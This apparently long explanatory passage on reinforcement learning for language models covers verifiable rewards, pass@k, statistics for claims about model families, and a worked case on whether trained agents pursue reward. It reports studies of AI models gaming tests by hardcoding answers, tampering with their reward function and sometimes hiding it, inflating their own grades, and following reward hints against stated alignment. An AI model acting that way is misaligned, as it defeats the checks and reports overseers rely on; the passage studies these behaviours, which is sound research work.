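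J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A coin toss has J = 0. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with just 30% flipped (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts only slower learning.

A checker's error does more harm if the model can learn to trigger it. In another experiment, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and by the end of training only 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A claim about training with "verifiable rewards" therefore also depends on the checker.

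### New abilities or old ones

If random rewards can raise a score, correct rewards may also mostly bring out what the model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

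Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen from over 99% to 50%, because extra attempts no longer help it solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across several model families and in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. For 24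 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model had reached the correct answer through valid reasoning at least once.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new reasoning, so the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

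The conclusion depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model assigns almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so with enough attempts the base model would produce nearly any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use practical values of k, up to 1,024. A "new ability" is then something the base model doesn't do in about a thousand attempts. Someone who needs the right answer the first time could reasonably use a lower threshold, and by that standard training creates many new abilities.

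### Starting probability and partial credit

Clay and colleagues tested the limit by controlling how often the model showed a behaviour before training. In one task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation, and in another it had to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions lie on two lines of 67 and 51 points that share only the origin, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

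A sparse reward gave credit only for complete success. A dense reward also gave partial credit. For the quotation, the model got more credit the fewer letters it would have to change. For the maths problem, credit depended on how many of five steps a second language model judged correct. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Task and starting model | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
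|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Maths problem, same model first trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With a sparse reward, a model that starts out producing the quotation in 3.52% of responses produces it at least once in 25% of groups of eight. At a starting rate of 0.48%, this happens in only 4% of groups, and the model learns nothing from the others. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the table, never began to improve. When Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the quotation, raising its starting rate to 42.8%, the same sparse reward raised the rate to 100%. This is strong evidence that the starting rate made the difference,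 since the model's size and design stayed the same.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support in the base model", contrary to Yue and colleagues. The table supports a weaker claim, because only models that could already succeed occasionally learned, and those that started at 0% stayed there even with partial credit. A model that succeeds 0.48% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count the quotation as something it could already produce. The experiment shows that partial credit can make a rare behaviour common where a sparse reward fails, which is compatible with the base model limiting what training can teach.

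The model trained to avoid 117 did learn something from the dense reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the amount the reward function gives for completing all five steps with a wrong final answer or for answering 118, which results from counting the origin twice. The model may therefore have relearned most of the derivation while still avoiding 117.

Wu and colleagues report another apparent exception. After training with correct rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Training can therefore exceed the untrained model's pass@16, but the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) defends the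 opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues' for training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. For now, the claim that "reinforcement learning only reweights existing abilities" is best restricted to the training regimes that researchers have tested, with the number of attempts stated.

### How much room training leaves

Porby, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, has proposed a more general way to sort training regimes, by how tightly the training constrains the solution. He argues that the label "reinforcement learning" is a poor guide to how predictable a system will be, since one can even design rewards that reproduce the updates of supervised learning.

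Porby compares two ways to train a simulated two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. With a sparse reward, the robot earns nothing until it reaches the top. With a dense one, it gets feedback on every step, down to the position of each toe. If training with the sparse reward succeeded, the robot might reach the top without walking, for example by exploiting an error in the physics simulator that launches it across the landscape. The dense reward rules out most such surprises. But training with the sparse reward would almost certainly fail, because the robot is even less likely to succeed by accident than an agent guessing at the 20-choice lock. He says sparse rewards succeed in practice only when something else guides the search, such as a powerful model of the world.

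He makes a similar contrast between online and offline learning. In online learning, the policy generates new data as it changes, so it can discover behaviour that nobody anticipated. In offline learning, it works from a fixed set of data and has less room to explore. But fixed data don't always make the result predictable. When Mao and colleagues used stored responses with random rewards, which gave the learner no consistent direction, one of the 16 runs ended far above the rest.

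Byrnes agreed that a search with very little guidance won't work and that one with a great deal of guidance will produce roughly what people expect. But he objected that a system in between can have enough guidance to succeed and still find solutions its programmers never imagined. His example was MuZero. As with AlphaZero, someone reading its source code might infer that it will win, but not how. He added that future techniques might supply the missing guidance automatically, for example by building world models or turning a sparse reward into a dense one.

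In reply, porby said he didn't disagree about the middle ground. He regards automatic guidance as another constraint on the search, which gives an observer some basis for predicting where the search will go. He also thinks one can make useful claims about MuZero without knowing its strategies, for example that the original version won't pretend to share its designers' aims.

The two positions are compatible if the claim specifies what it predicts. MuZero's training narrows the outcome to winning and leaves the moves open. Clay and colleagues' dense reward also left some freedom, since the successful models combined partial steps into valid solutions unlike the one the researchers had used for fine-tuning. It isn't clear how to measure "room" in general, and porby doesn't offer a number. His proposal is more useful for deciding which parts of a regime to examine than for defining a class.

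### What a claim should report

The evidence supports a claim such as "Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve on MATH-500 after GRPO training on maths problems with coin-toss rewards and no KL penalty". Even with all these details, "can" is the right word, because in Chen and colleagues' runs accuracy sometimes fell. Someone who makes a claim about a class of trained language models should report:

- Starting model: the exact checkpoint, any earlier fine-tuning, and how often it already shows the behaviour, with the number of attempts behind that figure.
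- Prompts: their source, number and subjects, and the instructions and template around each question.
- Reward: what the checker tests, how often it wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, and whether it gives partial credit.
- Update rule: the algorithm, group size, learning rate, clipping limits and strength of the KL penalty.
- Data collection: whether the model generates new responses as it learns or trains on stored ones, and the sampling temperature and length limit.
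- Amount of training: the number of steps and runs, and whether the result is an average or the best run.
- Evaluation: the benchmark, any evidence that the model saw it in pretraining, the number of attempts per problem, and the untrained model's score with the prompt that suits it best.

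## Testing a restricted claim

Suppose a company claims that language models of about 8 billion parameters cheat on fewer than 30% of impossible programming problems after GRPO training with unit tests as the reward. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs. A problem is impossible if its tests contradict its instructions, so no program that follows the instructions can pass. A model cheats if it writes a program that detects the test inputs and returns stored answers.

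To test the claim, researchers have to define what counts as a single case, sample cases from across the class, set a fixed measure of cheating and estimate the uncertainty of the result. Finally, they have to test the claim on models that weren't used to form it.

### What counts as one case

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares such experiments with studies of rats in a maze. An agent is like a single rat, an algorithm with all its settings fixed is like a subspecies, and an algorithm with some settings left open is like a species. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and have different experiences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a simulated robot arm whose starting weights happened to favour extreme forces. The arm started spinning and never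 learned to stop. The behaviour of that one agent is poor evidence of what the algorithm usually does.

With language models, a test can be repeated at more levels. Sampling 1,000 programs from one finished model gives a precise estimate for that model only. Repeating the GRPO training with new seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) shows how much the result depends on chance in that stage. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% for three seeds of its last training stage. All three runs shared the same earlier stages, so they don't measure how much results vary across the whole pipeline, a limit noted in the paper.

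The company's claim covers many starting models, so each starting model counts as one case. A thousand programs from one trained model, or ten training runs from one checkpoint, still count as one case.

### Sampling across the class

A new seed changes only the random numbers, so 100 runs of one algorithm on one task can't show how much the result depends on the algorithm or the task. In the whisky grid, for example, all the Q-learning runs behaved the same way, and all the empirical Sarsa runs behaved the opposite way.

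*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared four algorithms on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, DDPG came first with an average return of 5,037 and TRPO last with about 1,255, but on Swimmer TRPO came first with 214 and DDPG last with 31. Results also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network and settings, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The choice of algorithm can matter on the simplest tasks too. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO drifts towards whichever of two equally good actions was initially more likely, while REINFORCE behaves as expected.

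The company should therefore list what varies within its class, such as model families, problem sets and training software, and sample from all of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends varying incidental factors such as seeds and data order. It describes a 2021 study in which randomising many such factors together gave about the same estimate as controlling each one, using about 1/51 of the computing. Fixing the factors gave a precise estimate, but only for one arbitrary combination of them.

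### Fixing the measure beforehand

A high score doesn't always mean that the agent shows the behaviour. Henderson and colleagues point out that a Swimmer agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without really swimming.

Unanswered questions cause a similar problem for language models. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that all the models of this size attempted, the two scored 17.4% and 17.1%. Whether the second model counts as better depends on how one scores a missing answer. Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the difference, since a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, without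 reinforcement learning, left only 76 unanswered.

Decisions about the analysis can matter as much. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranks eight model variants and then audits its own results. The full ranking failed the audit, and four other results depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before classifying a slow model as unavailable. The company should decide before seeing any results whether a program that stores only some of the answers is cheating, and how to count responses that hit the length limit.

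### When a behaviour never appears

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of training runs, the probability that none of n independent runs shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n. The bound is about 18% for 15 runs without a case, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

The bound applies only to further runs of the same setup. Three hundred runs of one model on one problem set, all without cheating, place no limit on how often another model cheats. The runs also have to be independent, and the measure has to catch every case of cheating. If it catches only half of them, the bound for 100 runs rises from 3% to about 6%.

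Small samples can miss common failures. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one of them, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed. Someone who trained only five agents on this task would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

### Estimates from a handful of runs

According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. They also trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A significance test on the groups' averages wrongly indicated that they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a few of those splits will produce very different averages by chance.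 The experiment therefore shows that averages of five runs can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly sampled smaller sets of these runs. They found that reliable median scores would take 50 to 100 runs, more than most research projects can run. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had compared medians from three or five runs.

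"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting an interval instead of a single number. To compute it, one redraws the runs for each game at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the overall score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. The paper also replaces the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, which gives much narrower intervals. The method works well with ten runs, but its intervals are too narrow with three. Because it redraws runs and keeps the 26 games fixed, the interval applies to new runs on those games and doesn't cover performance on other games.

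Individual runs can differ widely even when the interval around their average is narrow. Tanaka and Mahmood note that the uncertainty of an average shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, while the spread between runs stays the same. On the pendulum task, a precise average would hide the 30% of runs that failed. They suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

### Three families with ten seeds each

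Suppose the company trains one model from each of three families, A, B and C, using ten seeds for each model. The models cheat on 10%, 22% and 40% of the impossible problems on average, for an overall average of 24%. Within each family, the standard deviation between seeds is 6 percentage points.

The three family averages have a variance of 228. Seeds alone would account for 6²/10 = 3.6 of this. The remaining 224.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 points between families, so the family matters far more than the seed.

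The table shows 95% intervals for the average cheating rate across families of this kind. The first two rows use the same data. The last row assumes ten families with the same average and the same two kinds of spread.

| Design | Training runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three families, treating all 30 runs as independent | 30 | 19% to 29% |
| Three families, treating each family as one case | 30 | 0% to 62% |
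| Ten families with one seed each | 10 | 12% to 36% |

Because the ten runs in each family resemble one another, the first interval is wrong for a claim about families, even though it seems to confirm that the average is below 30%. The second interval is correct if the families are like a random sample, and it leaves the claim undecided. More seeds would hardly narrow it, but ten families with one run each would give a much better estimate with a third of the training. The 30 runs do support claims about the individual families, such as that family C cheats on 36% to 44% of the problems.

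Ordinary samples from finished models can be separated in the same way. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found large differences between models in all three of its settings, while the effect of changing the prompt within a model depended heavily on the setting. In one setting, two models behaved almost identically across three seeds. Those runs all used finished models, so they don't show whether retraining the models would give the same results.

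### Seeds and settings in language model results

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated published reasoning models under standard conditions. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each, most models' scores had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points between evaluation seeds. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8. Leaving out the chat template lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models.

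Most of the models trained with reinforcement learning from the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B showed no significant improvement over it. DeepScaleR was the clear exception. Training from base models gave much stronger results. One method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500. The repeated evaluations used published checkpoints, so a failed comparison is evidence about one checkpoint, not about every run of the method that produced it.

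Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared when both sides of the comparison had the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the test. Reported and reproduced AIME'24 scores differed by 7.87 points for one model and 6.14 for another. They caution that some of these gaps reflect differences in the metric as well as real differences between policies.

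Training seeds affect some results much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model that reasons in Greek, trained three times with only the seed changed. Accuracy differed enough between the runs to invalidate five conclusions the researchers had already written down. The paper estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per method, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, in traces of 132 to 152 words. Similarly, *QLPO* (2026) reports that a new training method made little difference to accuracy compared with the variation between seeds, but consistently shortened responses, by 27% for one model and 49% for another.

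Other results are more stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation of coding scores across three training seeds was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained two methods with the same three seeds at two model sizes, and the new method led by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six pairs. Whether a two-point gain is meaningful therefore depends on the setup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against using an estimate of variation from another model or set of tasks.

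Some apparent seed effects have other causes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a result that seemed impossible to reproduce until the researchers found that a software library update had changed it. The paper recommends recording the versions of the model, the software and the evaluation script. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most providers of commercial models don't let users set a seed, so it relies on repeated runs.

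### Cases that played no part in the claim

Patterson and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms in two stages. The first experiment selects the settings, and the second compares the algorithms using new runs of those settings. Without the new runs, luck would inflate the scores of the selected settings. For example, if ten settings are equally good and each gets one run, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the highest-scoring setting can be expected to score about 7.7 points above its true average.

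The same applies to a general claim. If the company chose the figure of 30% after looking at families A, B and C, it can't use those families to confirm the figure. The company has to state the prediction and the measure first, then train models from other families. To support "at least 90% of families" with 95% confidence, it needs 29 new families without a counterexample.

There may not be 29 independent families to test, because many models learn from overlapping text and some learn from each other's outputs. If there are not, it is better to name the families tested and make the claim only about them.

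### Common failures and how they show

**Selected seeds.** Henderson and colleagues observed that researchers sometimes reported only their best few runs. If run scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging only the best three of ten runs raises the reported score by about 5 points. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes this as a multiple-comparisons problem, which researchers can introduce without noticing. Warning signs are an unreported number of runs or a number that changes between comparisons.

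*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows why it helps to publish results for every seed. Its new method beat GRPO consistently only with 256 attempts per problem, where it led by 2.3 to 4.4 points under all three seeds. With one attempt, it won by 1 point under the seed used in the main experiment but lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points under the other two.

A baseline that scores lower than it does in other people's work is a sign that one method was tuned more than another. Chandak and colleagues found this in most of the seven reinforcement learning papers they examined. In some cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under a better evaluation. In a LessWrong discussion of their critique, a reader objected that a better evaluation might raise both scores equally. Nobody had tested the trained models that way, and Chandak and colleagues replied that,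 as far as they knew, the weights had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers provide insufficient evidence, which is fairer than calling their results false. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning, 60 of which underreported the performance of the conventional methods.

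When a benchmark is older than the model, its problems may have been in the training data, or researchers may have adjusted their methods to them. Either way, gains tend to vanish on newer problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a training method called LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME'24, but its score on the 2025 contest fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. The newer problems are also harder, which could hide a real improvement. But DeepScaleR gained about 8 points over its starting model on both contests, so gains can carry over to newer problems.

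### Redrawing the class after a counterexample

Suppose the company claimed that every family cheats on fewer than 30% of the problems. Family C cheats on 40%, so the claim is false. The company could exclude C by name, but the claim would then be a true report about A and B, with no prediction about a fourth family. It could restrict the claim to "well-behaved models", but if that means models that rarely cheat, the claim is true by definition. Or it could restrict the claim to models that cheated on fewer than 1% of the problems before GRPO training.

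The last restriction might be right, but A, B and C can't confirm it, because some property will nearly always separate one family from two others. If the company checks ten yes-or-no properties that have nothing to do with cheating, each as random as a coin toss, there is a 94% chance that at least one separates C from both A and B.

Redrawing the class is legitimate if the new condition doesn't refer to the result and a reader can check it before training. The company must apply the condition to every family, even if this excludes families that supported the original claim. It should also report the original claim and the counterexample, and test the new claim on new families. An explanation of why the condition matters makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't replace the new test.

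Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, look for such a condition behind several surprising findings, including that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset and that rewards needn't be very accurate. They attribute the conflicting conclusions to model–task alignment, or how well the model already suits the task. Alignment could also explain why coin-toss rewards help Qwen but not Llama. Restricting claims by alignment is useful if researchers measure it before training, for instance as the untrained model's success rate over many attempts.

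Mathematicians can narrow a claim without testing new cases if they have a proof for the cases that remain. For example, the theorem about unhackable rewards on finite sets of policies failed for sets of two, and adding a condition on visit counts repaired it. Experimenters have no such proof, so they need to test new cases each time they narrow a claim. After several exceptions, the claim may cover little more than the systems already tested, and a list of those systems would be more informative than a general claim.

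## A worked case: do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner argued in 2022 that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above everything else. Many researchers had assumed they would, because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. Turner and others have since narrowed the claim several times, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested parts of it on language models.

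### What the claim covers

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. For example, a reward-optimising delivery cart would choose an increase in its payment counter over delivering the goods. The definition concerns only choices, so the cart could meet it without representing reward internally.

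The thesis also concerns motives, because the word "intrinsically" excludes an agent that wants reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Such an agent could meet the definition of a reward optimiser without refuting the thesis. The thesis is about trained policies, covers all deep reinforcement learning agents, and is worded as "never". Other passages in the same essay make weaker claims, and one includes the concession that reward can be an agent's goal.

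### One policy-gradient update

Turner's argument rests on what an update does to a policy. Suppose a cleaning robot sees a can and either bins it or leaves it, with equal probability. Its policy has a single parameter θ, the log-odds (or logit) of binning the can, which starts at 0. The robot bins the can, the reward is 1, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient of log π(bin) with respect to θ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so REINFORCE gives

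θ = 0 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

and the probability of binning rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.512.

The policy receives the camera image as input, and the reward of 1 is used only in the update. A reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.488. The calculation is the same whether the reward comes from a sensor in the bin or from a person pressing a button.

In a large network, the update strengthens whatever contributed to the action. If the robot binned the can because it recognised rubbish, the update strengthens that response. It would strengthen a desire for reward only if such a desire had helped produce the action. Turner adds that selecting policies for high reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the bin is the only red object, the robot may learn to approach red objects. He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness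 but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness itself.

One objection is that the optimal policy may be to seize the reward. Suppose the robot can press the reward button itself, for a reward of 10. A robot trained with table-based Q-learning would discover this if it tried every action in every state often enough, and would then leave the can and press the button. By the behavioural definition, it would be a reward optimiser. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), exploiting the reward channel is optimal in most work on such tampering, and the question is whether agents find the exploit. Turner replies that real agents won't explore so thoroughly, because one that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A robot trained with policy gradients gets no update in favour of pressing the button if it never presses it.

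Turner also thinks that a robot that already wants rubbish in bins, and understands what the button does, has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to want something else. This is plausible for an agent with settled goals and foresight, but Turner assumes that training has already given the robot a goal other than reward.

### From "will not" to "will not necessarily"

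Byrnes largely agreed with the essay but found parts of it too broad and too confident. He would have written that agents "will not necessarily" come to value reward, because he saw no argument that ruled it out. One example is enough to establish this weaker claim, and the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is a good candidate.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's conclusions to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He expected similar conclusions to hold for model-based methods, except for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to get the highest reward.

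A respondent on LessWrong narrowed the claim differently, saying that running a policy trained with current methods need not produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. He considers this version more obvious and less interesting. He adds that some agents do try to build reward maximisers, namely the researchers who keep redesigning algorithms until the trained policies score well. Turner had considered this selection pressure from researchers and thought it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

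One reader replied that the restatement is not strictly narrower, because it concerns a different behaviour. The reader took Turner's main claim to be that an AI, however intelligent, would not rewrite its reward software to output the largest possible number. The restatement concerns whether current systems try to maximise the reward function as it stands.

### Gwern's two networks

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose essays include *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, objects that Turner's claim fails even for model-free policy gradients, because such an algorithm can train a network that then does its own learning from reward.

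His example is a choice between two arms, left and right. A network without inputs learns through REINFORCE to choose left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the rewards, the network still chooses left. If training resumes, the network shifts towards right only slowly. Suppose that, after the swap, right gives a reward of 1 on 80% of attempts and left on 20%. A one-parameter policy that starts by choosing left 99% of the time, with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, needs nearly 2,000 further attempts on average before it chooses both arms equally often.

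Now suppose the network is recurrent, so it has a memory, and it receives its past actions and rewards as inputs. The same algorithm trains it in an environment where the arms occasionally swap. After training, its weights no longer change, but it still switches arms after a few failures.

The number of failures before the best policy switches arms depends on how often swaps happen. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a swap at each step, the odds that one has just happened are about 1 to 999. A failure is four times as likely on the worse arm as on the better one, so each failure multiplies these odds by 4. The odds are 256 to 999 after four failures and 1,024 to 999 after five, so the best policy switches after the fifth. A network trained with REINFORCE can learn to approximate this calculation, although the algorithm contains no model of the arms and no rule about swaps.

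Gwern takes the example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. Botvinick's group at DeepMind used a model-free algorithm to train recurrent networks on series of such problems, and found that the networks kept adapting to new problems with their weights frozen. In a task designed to distinguish model-free from model-based learning, a network's choices resembled those of a model-based learner.

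These experiments show that a training algorithm that doesn't plan for reward can produce a policy that does. They don't settle whether the recurrent network values reward, because the bandit has no task apart from getting it. The network responds to its reward input, so if someone held that input at 1 while the left arm gave no reward, the network would keep choosing left. Gwern also points out that a short rule that switches arms after enough failures could replace the trained network, and few people would say that such a rule values anything.

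The training algorithm alone therefore doesn't tell us whether an agent pursues reward. REINFORCE trained both networks. They differed because the recurrent network had memory and access to past rewards, and its environment made tracking rewards useful. If the arms had never swapped during training, "always choose left" would have been enough for the recurrent network too. Conversely, a model-based algorithm can train a policy that needs little compute and just repeats the actions that planning used to produce.

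### Systems that compare rewards while they run

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the software returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. With 16 independent responses, the winner scores on average at about the 94th percentile of the model's outputs. If a fluent wrong answer scores 0.9 and a correct one 0.6, the software returns the wrong one. The complete system is therefore a reward optimiser by Turner's definition, even if the language model was never trained with reinforcement learning.

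Tree search is harder to classify. AlphaZero's search favours moves with a high estimated value and gives a bonus to moves it has rarely explored. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's objection counted this as optimising for reward. Turner did not expect tree search to optimise for reward when it uses a neural network to evaluate positions, and suggested that the share of computation spent on search probably matters most.

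We can't decide this case using Turner's definition. AlphaZero's model contains only board positions and legal moves, so it never has to choose between winning and merely recording a win. AlphaZero does search for moves with the highest predicted result, but we can't infer from this what a similar system would do if it could edit the scoreboard.

### Why reward hacking leaves the motive open

Neither the formal definition of reward hacking nor the informal one in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) mentions motives, but many people take language models' frequent cheating on programming tests as evidence that the models want reward.

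In a later essay, Turner argued that the term covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as storing the expected outputs of unit tests. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. He considers the observed cases almost purely specification gaming. If stored outputs pass the tests, a policy-gradient update makes storing outputs more probable whether or not the model thinks about reward, just as it made binning the can more probable.

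Reading the model's reasoning doesn't resolve the question either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. It may also want reward, either as a means to another goal or for its own sake.

Turner cites an experiment on reward tampering, in which a model alters its own reward function. Anthropic trained models on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattery to altering a checklist. It then gave them access to their reward function without training them to change it. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) reports tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), including seven in which the model tried to hide it. Turner gives a lower figure, 8 out of 33,000. Either figure refutes the claim that language models never tamper, but both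 are far too low to support the claim that they usually do. The counts don't show why the models tampered.

Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a desire for reward would have to form early in training, when the agent did not yet know about reward. Language models know the concept before reinforcement learning begins, so an update can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimiser by itself, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that

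- chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks;
- learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximise reward; and
- tries to influence the reward signal itself.

This claim is much better than the original because it specifies the behaviour, the training regime and a threshold. Its last condition also makes it considerably narrower than "trained agents don't pursue reward".

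### Experiments that separate reward from the task

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward.

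When Llama wrote summaries in the selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades but still answered 75% of arithmetic problems correctly.

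Training can therefore raise the reward while making performance on the task worse. But the model may have only learned a fixed habit of always writing a high grade, like always choosing the left arm. A better test would be to change which grades earn reward once training is over, tell the model, and see whether it adapts without further updates.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, similarly studied policies that could see a payoff on a display. In their simulated MoneyWorld, the trained policies pursued the displayed payoff in new domains, at the expense of the real task. When the researchers rewrote the display, the policies followed it. Policies that had never seen the display stayed honest. A model trained only on harmless money tasks also gave up a safe action that it otherwise always took when the display showed a payoff for an unsafe one. It went back to the safe action once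 the display was hidden, which a fixed habit can't explain. The result concerns policies that observe their payoff, as Gwern's recurrent network does and Turner's cleaning robot does not.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses a similar conflict to test versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. In its prompts, the user asks for an odd or even number, and a hint indicates that the other kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying the most conspicuous number. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned.

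### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI regards hints in a prompt as an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, because models can treat claims in their context as suspect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers.

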